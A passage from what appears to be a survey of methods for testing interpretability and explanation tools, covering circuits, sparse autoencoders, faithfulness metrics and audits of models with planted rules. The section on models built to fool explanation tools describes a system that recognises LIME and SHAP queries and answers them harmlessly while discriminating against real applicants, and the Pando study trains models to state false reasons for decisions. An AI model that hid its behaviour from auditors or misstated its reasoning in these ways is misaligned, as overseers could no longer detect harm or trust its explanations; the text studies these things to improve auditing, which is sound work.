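The paper gives the example of a very small network that receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher looks for the circuit, meaning the parts of the network that produce the behaviour, by switching off everything else and checking that the output stays the same. Three circuits pass this test perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves A alone and B alone, which are interchangeable.

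If an engineer believed the circuit was A and removed A to fix a fault, the fault would remain. This situation is called overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the effect. A better experiment is to force A to 1 while X is 0. The network then outputs 1, but it would output 0 if only B mattered. Forcing B to 1 in the same way rules out the explanation that only A matters, which leaves only the circuit with both parts.

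In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between candidate explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network's internal causes and effects. Larger networks have more redundant parts, so there is little reason to expect them to have fewer competing explanations.

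Some researchers believe that a network implements one true algorithm and that their job is to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not dispute this, but points out that they still need evidence that singles out one algorithm. Until they have it, they should report all the explanations that fit. For the small network, they would report that "either A or B is enough".

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

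SAEs produce too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers have language models do it. One model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description. A model then uses the description to pick out which words in other texts activate the feature. The feature's automated interpretability score measures how well it does this. Researchers have treated a high average score as evidence that an SAE found something real.

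Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on three random versions of each: the model before training, one with all its weights redrawn at random, and one with everything except the original word vectors redrawn. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so that no word looked the same twice. They scored 100 features from each SAE.

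For the largest model, scores from the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low.

The features in the trained and random models were different. One feature in an untrained model responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. In a randomised model, another responded to "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and "Hans Christian Anderson". Such features are easy to describe and predict because each follows a single word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. In the trained model it spread further in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, but in the random models it did not. Their result shows that the average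 score can't distinguish a feature that follows a learned concept from one that follows a single word. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Earlier work they cite found clear differences between trained and random networks, in one-layer language models and in models trained on chess games.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and left the language model unchanged. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction and adds the active ones together to rebuild the network's activity. One comparison method fixed the encoder at its random starting values, another fixed the decoder, and a third, called soft-frozen, let the decoder's directions move but kept each one close to its random start. On Gemma-2-2B, a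 small Google model, the soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones. They scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and rebuilt 79% of the variation in the network's activity, compared with 85%. They did as well or better at editing single facts, such as changing the country a city belongs to without changing its language.

The soft-frozen SAE is only partly random. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which leaves up to 36% of each direction's squared length free to be learned, and its encoder learns without restriction. The fully frozen versions are a stricter comparison and did clearly worse on some measures. They rebuilt only 58% to 60% of the variation and scored about 0.6 on editing facts, against a little over 0.7 for the trained SAE. However, with tens of thousands of features,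 some will match a concept by luck. In one setting, an SAE with a random decoder equalled the trained one at finding a single feature that identifies a concept, with both scoring 0.70 where guessing gives 0.50.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly found the most common features, which is a problem for an auditor looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour. The paper presents these results as a criticism of the scores rather than a verdict on SAEs, whose performance on practical tasks is a separate question.

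### Stability across seeds and small changes

A randomisation test checks that an explanation changes when it should. A stability test checks that it stays the same when it should. For the loan tool, a tester could make three changes:

- Run LIME again on the same application with a new random seed. The model and the applicant are the same, so any difference in the ranking is noise from the tool.
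- Change the applicant's income by £1. If the score hardly moves but the top reason changes, the applicant's letter depends on something trivial.
- Retrain the loan model from a different random start and explain the same refusal again.

The tester can report the results with a simple figure, such as the share of 100 runs in which missed payments remained among the top three reasons.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which small changes to the input, or a different random seed, radically changed explanations. It recommends repeating analyses across seeds, datasets and settings. Korznikov and colleagues cite evidence that two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data can learn different features. The features from one SAE are therefore a sample of what SAEs might find, and should not be used as an inventory of the model's concepts.

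An explanation's stability across retrained models is not enough to show whether it is correct. Two retrained loan models may refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and a faithful tool should report the difference. The bank then has a problem with its models, because the reason it gives the applicant depends on the random seed used in training. A tool that attributes every refusal to missed payments would be perfectly stable, as would an edge detector, because neither tool's output depends on the model.

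### Models built to fool the tools

All these tests assume that nobody is trying to cheat. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can build a discriminatory model that looks harmless in both tools' explanations. The trick exploits the altered copies of an application that LIME and SHAP run through the model. Many of those copies look like no real application because they combine, say, one person's very low income with another's very large mortgage.

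A dishonest lender can train a second model to recognise the artificial copies of applications that an explanation tool uses as queries. The system then decides real applications by race and artificial ones by a harmless rule based on an irrelevant feature. Most of the tool's queries trigger the harmless rule, so the tool reports harmless reasons while real applicants still face discrimination. Slack and colleagues demonstrated the attack on COMPAS data.

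Randomising the weights would not expose this attack. LIME and SHAP would pass that test because their explanations depend on the model, but they depend on its behaviour on inputs that no applicant would submit. A more relevant test is to plant a known bias, hide it in this way, and check whether the tool finds it. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. Filling in missing features with realistic combinations of values should also help, since it makes the tool's queries harder to distinguish from real applications. An auditor with access to the code could look for the switch directly. One with access only to the decisions could skip the explanation tool and compare how the system treats similar real applicants of different races, because the system is still biased on real applications.

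Honest lenders have a milder version of the same problem. Their models were not trained on applications with impossible combinations of income and debt, and may give odd results for them. An explanation built from such cases can be wrong even if nobody intended it to be.

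## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

A check against random models can rule out an explanation, but passing it does not show how closely the explanation matches the model. Researchers measure this with faithfulness metrics, most of which involve changing the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and recording how much the model's output changes. However, reasonable versions of this test can give opposite results for the same explanation.

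### Removing features, or keeping only those

Let s(x) be the model's score for the output being explained, here the score for refusing application x, and let R be the features that the explanation names. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language systems that justify an answer by picking out passages of text, introduced two widely used metrics:

- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)
- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

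Sufficiency measures how far the model's score falls when the model gets only the features named in the explanation, so a low number is good. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when those features are removed and the rest are kept, so a high number is good.

Suppose the loan model uses missed payments (A), high debt (B) and a recent job change (C), and gives these scores:

| Features the model sees | Refusal score |
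|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 |
| A alone | 0.6 |
| C alone | 0.2 |
| B and C (without A) | 0.8 |
| A and B (without C) | 0.6 |

An explanation that names missed payments has a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. An explanation that names the job change has a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The missed-payments explanation is therefore better on sufficiency, where lower scores are better, and the job-change explanation is better on comprehensiveness, where higher scores are better.

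Both metrics describe the model correctly. Missed payments produce a high score by themselves, but debt and the job change together would have produced a high score without the missed payments. The job change adds little by itself but adds 0.3 when the other two features are present. If the bank refuses applications that score above 0.7, this applicant would have got the loan without the job change, but would still have been refused without the missed payments.

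Computing each metric takes only one more run of the model. Comprehensiveness underrates a feature when other features can substitute for it, and sufficiency underrates a feature that affects the prediction only in combination with others. Both scores also tend to improve as the explanation gets longer. An explanation that names every feature has a perfect sufficiency score of zero, so a fair comparison requires explanations of equal length.

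### Checking the numbers and the order

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness ignore the numbers that an attribution method gives to each feature. Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), tests them:

Infidelity = average over perturbations I of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

In this formula, I is a change to the input, φ is the list of importance scores, and φ · I is the change in output that those scores predict. The rest of the formula compares this prediction with the actual change in the model's output. Suppose a tester removes either missed payments or the job change, with equal probability. The output drops by 0.1 when missed payments are removed and by 0.3 when the job change is removed. An explanation that gives missed payments a score of 0.3 and the job change a score of 0.1 is off by 0.2 each time, so its infidelity is 0.2², or 0.04. Swapping the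 two scores reduces the infidelity to zero.

Infidelity is in squared units, so its square root is easier to interpret. The 0.012 in Sarpong and Commey's credit-risk example would correspond to a typical error of about 11 percentage points if the tester measured it on the probability of default. Infidelity takes more compute than sufficiency because each perturbation requires another run of the model. Its main weakness is that the tester chooses the perturbations. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* showed that many attribution methods are each optimal for some choice of perturbations, so a low infidelity may only mean that the tester picked ones that suit the method.

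Deletion and insertion curves test the order of the features. *RISE* (2018) proposed them for image classifiers, arguing that human ratings cannot establish whether an explanation gives the true cause of a decision. For an input with d features:

- Deletion = (1/d) × the sum, for i from 1 to d, of s(x with the top i features removed)
- Insertion = (1/d) × the sum, for i from 1 to d, of s(x with only the top i features kept)

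A good ranking makes the score fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so low deletion results and high insertion results are better. In the loan example, deleting in the order A, B, C gives scores of 0.8 and then 0.2, while the order C, B, A gives 0.6 and 0.6. The last step removes everything in both cases. The ranking that starts with missed payments therefore does better on deletion, although the job change did better on comprehensiveness when the tester removed only one feature. A, B, C also does better on insertion, averaging 0.70 compared with 0.63 for C, B, A.

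Computing the curves requires running the model at every step, which is quick for three features but slow for the tens of thousands of pixels in a photograph. Testers therefore remove pixels in batches or sample some of the steps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from something like a black rectangle. It also reports that maps marking a small region sharply score better on deletion, while maps that spread importance more widely score better on insertion. A company that compared tools on only one of the curves could therefore choose a tool for the shape of its maps rather than for how well they match the model.

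### Retraining the model without the important features

When a score falls after deletion, the model may have lost information it relied on, or it may have reacted badly to a strange input. Remove and retrain (ROAR), which *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced, tries to separate these possibilities by training new models that are used to inputs with gaps:

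1. Rank the features of every training and test example with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top 10%, say, of features in each example with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model on the altered data and measure its accuracy on the altered test examples.
4. Repeat with larger shares of the features, and again with features picked at random.

If the method has found important features, removing them should reduce accuracy more than removing features at random. The random comparison is essential because photographs contain so much repeated information that a network can stay accurate after many pixels are removed. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop for Integrated Gradients and two other methods until 70% of the pixels were removed.

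Most of the computation in ROAR goes to retraining. The original procedure trains five models for each method at each level of removal. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) trained three, but with eight methods and five levels that meant 120 training runs. This was too many for ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs, so the experiment used a collection of very small images instead. A bank could run ROAR on a small credit model, but retraining a large language model 120 times to compare explanation tools would be impractical.

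Another limitation of ROAR is that it scores a series of retrained models, while a bank usually wants to know about the model it already has. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR therefore indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which features a particular model uses. Suppose the bank deletes missed payments from all its past applications and retrains. The new model may learn the same thing from late fees, in which case accuracy will barely fall. ROAR would then give a low score to an explanation method that had correctly reported the old model's reliance on missed payments. The paper that introduced ROAR acknowledges that accuracy may not drop until every redundant copy of the information has been removed.

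*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels can also give the retrained model new cues. For example, a bird-shaped hole still identifies a bird. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry heat maps, both in ROAR and in a related benchmark called ROAD. This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so removing scattered pixels has little effect, while using a blurry map removes whole regions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had already reported that smoothing its own maps was enough to bring their ROAR results level with those of the leading methods.

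### What to put in place of a removed feature

Like SHAP, each of these tests needs a reference value to replace a removed feature, and the choice of value can determine the result. For example, suppose a model multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by 0.5, then adds the results. The inputs are 0.1 and 4.

| Test | Change from the first input | Change from the second input | More important |
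|---|---|---|---|
| Set the input to zero | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | Second |
| Add noise that averages 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | First |

Both rows use the same model, which is simple enough to understand completely. Setting an input to zero measures how much its current value contributes to the output, while adding noise measures how sensitive the output is to changes in that input.

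In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result for linear models, where the choice of reference value determines which methods get the best possible deletion score. When the reference value is zero, the best methods are those that multiply the gradient by the input, or that are equivalent to doing so in a linear model, such as Integrated Gradients. When the tester adds uniform noise, the best are plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

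Picard and colleagues then varied the reference value for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. They computed insertion and deletion scores for 14,000 explanations with 11 reference values, including random noise, a single colour, a local average and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking of the attribution methods changed greatly with the reference value, while the insertion ranking was much steadier. This steadiness seems to reflect how the network handles strange images rather than a strength of the metric. About 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the network's training data, as measured by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal activity, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. Insertion was also less steady on a second type of network.

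A good reference value should remove the information in a region and leave an image that the network can process normally. None of the 11 reference values did both, and the ones that removed more information produced stranger images. The network often confidently assigned a class even to an image made up entirely of the reference value.

Filling the gap with realistic content from an image generator does not solve the problem. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the tester deletes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the rest of the scene. The classifier's score stays high, so a correct explanation gets a poor rating. They instead propose searching for an image that produces zero activity just before the network's final layer. This improved the trade-off but did not remove it, and the search has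 to be repeated for each model.

With a loan application, the tester can at least choose a meaningful reference value. For example, zero is an ordinary number of missed payments. Where zero would be implausible, as with income, the tester can use the value from a similar applicant to keep the application realistic, but the result then depends on which applicant the tester chose.

A changed reference value can also make a new method look better than it is. Papers on several recent methods reported large gains from replacing the straight path of Integrated Gradients with a curved one produced by an image generator. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) noticed that these methods had also changed the starting image, which serves as the reference value. They tested a straight path that started from random noise, and it matched or beat the generator-based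 methods on all six combinations of dataset and classifier. Most of the reported benefit had come from dropping the usual black starting image.

Kavak and Wachinger also found that one of the generator-based methods had used a reward trained on the same metric later used to evaluate it. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, openly do something similar by training a network to produce heat maps with the best possible insertion curves. They argue that anyone who accepts the metric should want to optimise it, and their maps also did well on some other measures and passed a randomisation test. Still, once a method has been trained on a metric, a high score on that metric is weak evidence of faithfulness, so the tester needs a different test.

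### When two tools explain the same decision differently

Practitioners often encounter these problems when two tools disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. One described a loan refusal where, in one explanation, bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in another it counted against it.

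Almost all the interviewees said that the raw numbers from different tools were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order, and in which direction they pushed the decision. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is

Feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If one tool lists missed payments, debt and job change, and another lists debt, missed payments and income, their feature agreement for k = 3 is 2/3. Their rank agreement, which also requires a feature to be in the same position, is zero. Two more measures check whether each top feature has the same direction in both lists, and one of them also requires the same position. The last two compare how the tools order any set of features the user cares about.

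They applied the measures to six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. Agreement was high in one case, with LIME and a sampling version of SHAP reaching a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs when the features were large patches. When the features were single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

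On tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient-times-input, but methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. Picard and colleagues' proof separates the same two groups. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, not because one of the methods is broken.

Most practitioners did not resolve disagreements on that basis. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and industry practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose the SHAP variant in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. The study was small and the participants had no stake in the decision, but the interviews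 suggest that working data scientists regularly face the same choice.

Agreement between tools doesn't prove faithfulness either, because both may use the same unsuitable reference value. Models can also be trained so that different explanation methods agree about them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to do this but takes no position on the value of the explanations.

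### What an attribution score cannot tell its reader

Someone who reads that income has a positive score will often conclude that a higher income would raise the model's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for many methods this inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output on reference data, as SHAP's shares do.
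- **Linearity.** If the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of getting the answer right in the two cases, for the least favourable model in each. The theorem is

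specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss also achieves 1, so in the worst case the scores are worth nothing for this purpose.

If income is a model's only feature, income's SHAP score is the model's output for an applicant minus its average output. Two such models can give an applicant the same output even if, near the applicant's income, the approval score rises with income in one and falls in the other. Their average outputs can also be equal, because the two curves can take any shape further away. SHAP then assigns income the same score in both models, so the SHAP score can't show whether earning more would help the applicant.

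The proof requires two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its present value, with some of the reference data lying outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the family of possible models is flexible enough that a model's behaviour near the applicant puts little constraint on its behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second assumption. Linear models do not, and SHAP does identify the direction correctly for them.

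Bilodeau and colleagues give some evidence that failures are not limited to rare worst cases. For a family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the true direction between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained 10 neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time across a range around its real value and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing at predicting the direction of the effect and at finding features to which the model was insensitive. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but all five methods were near chance on images.

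Unlike SHAP, gradients are guaranteed to show whether the output responds to a small enough change in the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. A bank that wants to know whether more income would help an applicant can run the application with 20 different incomes and compare the scores. This takes 20 runs per feature and gives the right answer for the values tried. If several features have to change together, the number of runs multiplies with each added feature.

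It is a mistake to read SHAP's numbers as the effects of changing a feature, though the theorem does not make the numbers themselves false. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who made this mistake in a study of clinical trials, where they took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

Correlated features cause a further problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions when one group of features is correlated, and recommends scoring the group as a whole. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated and equally good models rely on them differently. If one version of the loan model uses salary and a retrained version uses bank deposits, a ranking that stays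 the same must be wrong about one version, unless it leaves the order of the two features open. A lender can avoid this problem by grouping salary and deposits under "income", which omits little that an applicant would want to know.

### Testing attributions for language models

Removing words usually leaves a sentence that nobody would write, so a language model's output for it may be poor evidence of how the model processed the original. Some recent tests instead use soft removal, which keeps each word's vector with a probability equal to the word's importance score and otherwise sets it to zero. The tester then measures how much the model's predictions change.

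Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in this test. A method that gives most words high scores keeps more of the text, so the model's predictions change less. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients and similar methods kept about 20. Random scores got 0.132 on the soft version of sufficiency, where higher is better, and beat six of the seven real methods.

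Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises the scores s₁ to s_m for the m words to a power α, chosen so that

(s₁^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

and repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95. Huang and Chan ran it on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using five datasets. Random scores now came last on sufficiency, as they should, and none of the real methods was clearly best. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. The top average on both models went to a method that Huang and Chan had designed themselves.

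Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or whether the methods rank the wrong words highest. Either way, the result gives little support to a product that highlights five words in a long document as the reason for an answer. The corrected test also has limits, because a text with some vectors set to zero is still unlike the model's normal input.

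### Whether the disagreement between tests is a fault

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank the same explanations differently. Their proof uses one model with four features and a score of 20. Removing the features singly lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, and take the two features with the highest scores in each when calculating sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

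| Scores given to features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The top row does better on infidelity because it gives the single-feature effects exactly. The bottom row does better on comprehensiveness because features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other, so removing either one hardly changes the score, but removing both lowers it by 19.

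To find where such tests differ, Shanklin and colleagues split each one into three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the tester runs through the model. The assessment rule determines what counts as a good response to each altered input, and the aggregation combines the results into one number. They describe eight existing metrics this way, including these:

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation |
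|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The input after random changes | The scores should predict the size of the change in output | Mean squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random groups of features replaced | Groups with higher total scores should cause bigger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | The output should fall | One value |
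| Sufficiency | The named features alone | The output should stay high | One value |
| Insertion | The top features, restored step by step | The output should be high | Mean |

Every part of the scheme can change the result. For example, multiplying all of an explanation's scores by ten does not change the correlation but can make infidelity far worse. ROAR does not fit the scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

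Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is not a measurement error. An explanation that lists missed payments could mean that they were enough for a refusal, that the applicant would have been approved without them, or that they added a certain amount to the score. Faithfulness requires the claim to be true but doesn't determine which claim the explanation makes. The tester has to choose which claim to test and justify the choice from the explanation's form, the rules that apply to it and its purpose. When Shanklin and colleagues tried this on credit notices, the setting justified only some of the choices.

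Shanklin and colleagues cite harsher conclusions from other researchers. One study found that some of these metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and another questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal at all for networks that process graphs. Other work they cite applied reliability tests from psychology to metrics for heat maps and found that the metrics did not measure the same thing.

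Both views have good evidence, but for different metrics. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give different results for the loan because they measure different things, and context can determine which matters. But no context could justify a test that gives random scores better results for keeping more words, or one whose result depends mostly on images the network was never meant to handle. Those measurements are faulty, and the sceptics are right that ranking explanation methods by such scores is worth little. The case for testing is much stronger when the claim is narrow and the altered inputs are realistic, as they can be for a credit model with a few dozen meaningful features.

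### Choosing and reporting a test

The choice should start from what the reader of the explanation will take it to mean:

| What the explanation claims | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| "Without these features the output would have been different" | Comprehensiveness |
| "These features were enough to produce the output" | Sufficiency |
| "Each number is the effect of removing that feature" | Infidelity, with removals as the perturbations |
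| "The features are in order of importance" | Deletion curve, with insertion as a second check |
| "Changing this feature would change the output" | Repeated runs of the model with different values |
| "Data like these can't support good predictions without these features" | ROAR |

A tester can then proceed in six steps:

1. Choose reference values that suit the claim and could occur in practice. Run the test with at least two, and report whether the ranking of methods changes.
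2. Check that the altered inputs resemble real ones, for example by measuring their distance from the nearest training examples. Report separately on those that don't.
3. Run the same test on random importance scores, with the same number of features removed or kept.
4. Try the test on a model whose important features are known, such as a short formula, and discard the test if it prefers a wrong explanation there.
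5. Group strongly correlated features before ranking them, or report that their order is uncertain.
6. Publish the results of every metric tried, including the unfavourable ones, next to the preset passing score.

The report should be specific enough for another team to repeat the test. An invented example for the loan model might read: "For 500 refused applications, we replaced the value behind the top reason with that of the most similar approved applicant. This reversed the refusal in 61% of cases, compared with 18% for a randomly chosen reason. Using the average applicant's value instead gave 66% and 24%. We had set a minimum of 50% for the top reason."

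## Testing interpretability tools against simpler methods

An explanation of a model can be accurate and still not be worth its cost. Suppose a bank buys a tool that reads its loan model's internal activity and reports that missed payments drive the model's refusals. If an analyst could learn the same thing in ten minutes by submitting a few altered applications, the tool has added nothing. Researchers call tools that read a model's internals white-box tools, and those that use only its inputs and outputs black-box tools. White-box tools usually cost more because they need access to the model's weights, and some, such as SAEs, need a long training run of their own. To justify that cost, they have to outperform a cheaper method on a task that somebody cares about.

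The comparison is fair only if both methods start with the same information. If the analyst using the interpretability tool has seen 50 past decisions and the analyst using the simpler method has seen 10, the extra decisions may explain the tool's better result. The same person or program should interpret both outputs, and the tester should put as much work into tuning the simpler method as into tuning the interpretability tool.

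The tester also needs to know the right answer, and nobody knows it for an ordinary loan model. One solution is to train a model to follow a rule, hide the rule from the investigator, and check whether the tool helps the investigator recover it.

### Hidden decision rules in 720 models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules in 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B. The models decide whether to buy a car, watch a film or treat a request as a policy violation. Each input has ten named fields, such as a car's price and colour. Each model follows its own randomly drawn decision tree, which uses one to four of the fields. A two-field tree might accept new cars under $50,000 and used cars under $20,000. The researchers kept only models that followed their tree with more than 95% accuracy.

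A third of the models learned to give only the answer. Another third learned to add the true reason, and the rest learned to add a false reason, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one. For example, a model in the last group might decide by price but give colour as the reason.

The test then ran in three steps:

1. An investigating program received ten of the model's decisions, chosen at random, and the output of one tool for those same ten inputs.
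2. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, wrote down the rule that seemed to fit.
3. GPT-4.1, an older model, applied that rule to 90 other inputs, and the experimenters counted how often it matched the real decision.

Only the tool's output varied between methods. The table gives the share of decisions that the program predicted correctly:

| What the program saw besides the ten decisions | Models that give no reasons | Models that give true reasons | Models that give false reasons |
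|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching is a refined gradient method that passes importance scores back through the network. Circuit tracing maps the chains of internal features that lead to an output. The logit lens shows which words the network would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer.

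When the models' stated reasons were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the reasons were false or missing, the two gradient methods improved the program's results by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points over using the decisions alone. SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable gain. The margins of error are about 2 points either way, so the gain from relevance patching is more certain than the gain from plain gradients.

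The gradient methods helped much more with finding the right fields than with predicting decisions. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields named in each proposed rule, taking off marks for missed fields and wrong ones. For models that gave no reasons, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. Prediction also requires the exact cut-offs, such as the $50,000, and ten decisions seldom reveal them. On four-field trees, the program predicted only 57% to 61% of decisions correctly with any of the tools. The tools mattered most when decisions were scarce, and with three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching was ahead by about 10 points.

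A program that did not use the models' internals came close to the best white-box result. It generated many candidate trees, kept those that fitted the ten decisions, and combined their votes on each new input. It scored 77.1% on models that gave no reasons and 78.5% on those that gave false reasons. The program was built on the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model would not have. Its scores still suggest that GPT-5.1 had not extracted all the information in the ten decisions, so part of the white-box gain may have been achievable without access to the model's internals.

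To see why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores each tool gave the fields in the car models. Whether the model's rule used a field accounted for 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, 19% for plain gradients and 2% for the logit lens. For the logit lens, which field was being scored accounted for 47%. Its scores mostly showed that the input mentioned a brand or a colour, which anyone could see by reading the input. SAE scores did no better than chance at separating the fields in the rule from the rest.

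They also gave an AI coding agent about 25 hours to improve the investigating program. It tried 78 versions, including some that used SAE features and attention weights. The best version was 1 to 2 points more accurate at predicting decisions than relevance patching, a difference within the margin of error.

Zhong and colleagues consider their test easy, since its rules are short and its fields clearly labelled, and infer that real audits will be at least as hard. This inference is weaker for SAEs, because the experiment used SAEs that Google had trained before anyone planted the rules. Those SAEs may have had no features that matched the rules, and an SAE trained on the altered models might do better.

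### The elicitation confounder

Many studies of white-box tools never measure what the investigator could have learned through elicitation, which means drawing information out of a model by prompting it. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. Suppose an auditor uses an SAE and finds that a loan model marks down applicants from certain postcodes. If prompting the model with a plain question would have revealed this, the SAE gets credit for information the auditor could have obtained without it.

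They prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the decisions the investigator has seen, V the model's own reasons, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the information that the tool's output adds about the new decision for someone who already knows the old decisions, the model's reasons and the new case. A tool can therefore raise the best possible accuracy only if it supplies relevant information that the investigator didn't already have. The gain cannot be negative, because the investigator can ignore the tool. If the model's reasons already state the whole rule, both I and the gain are zero.

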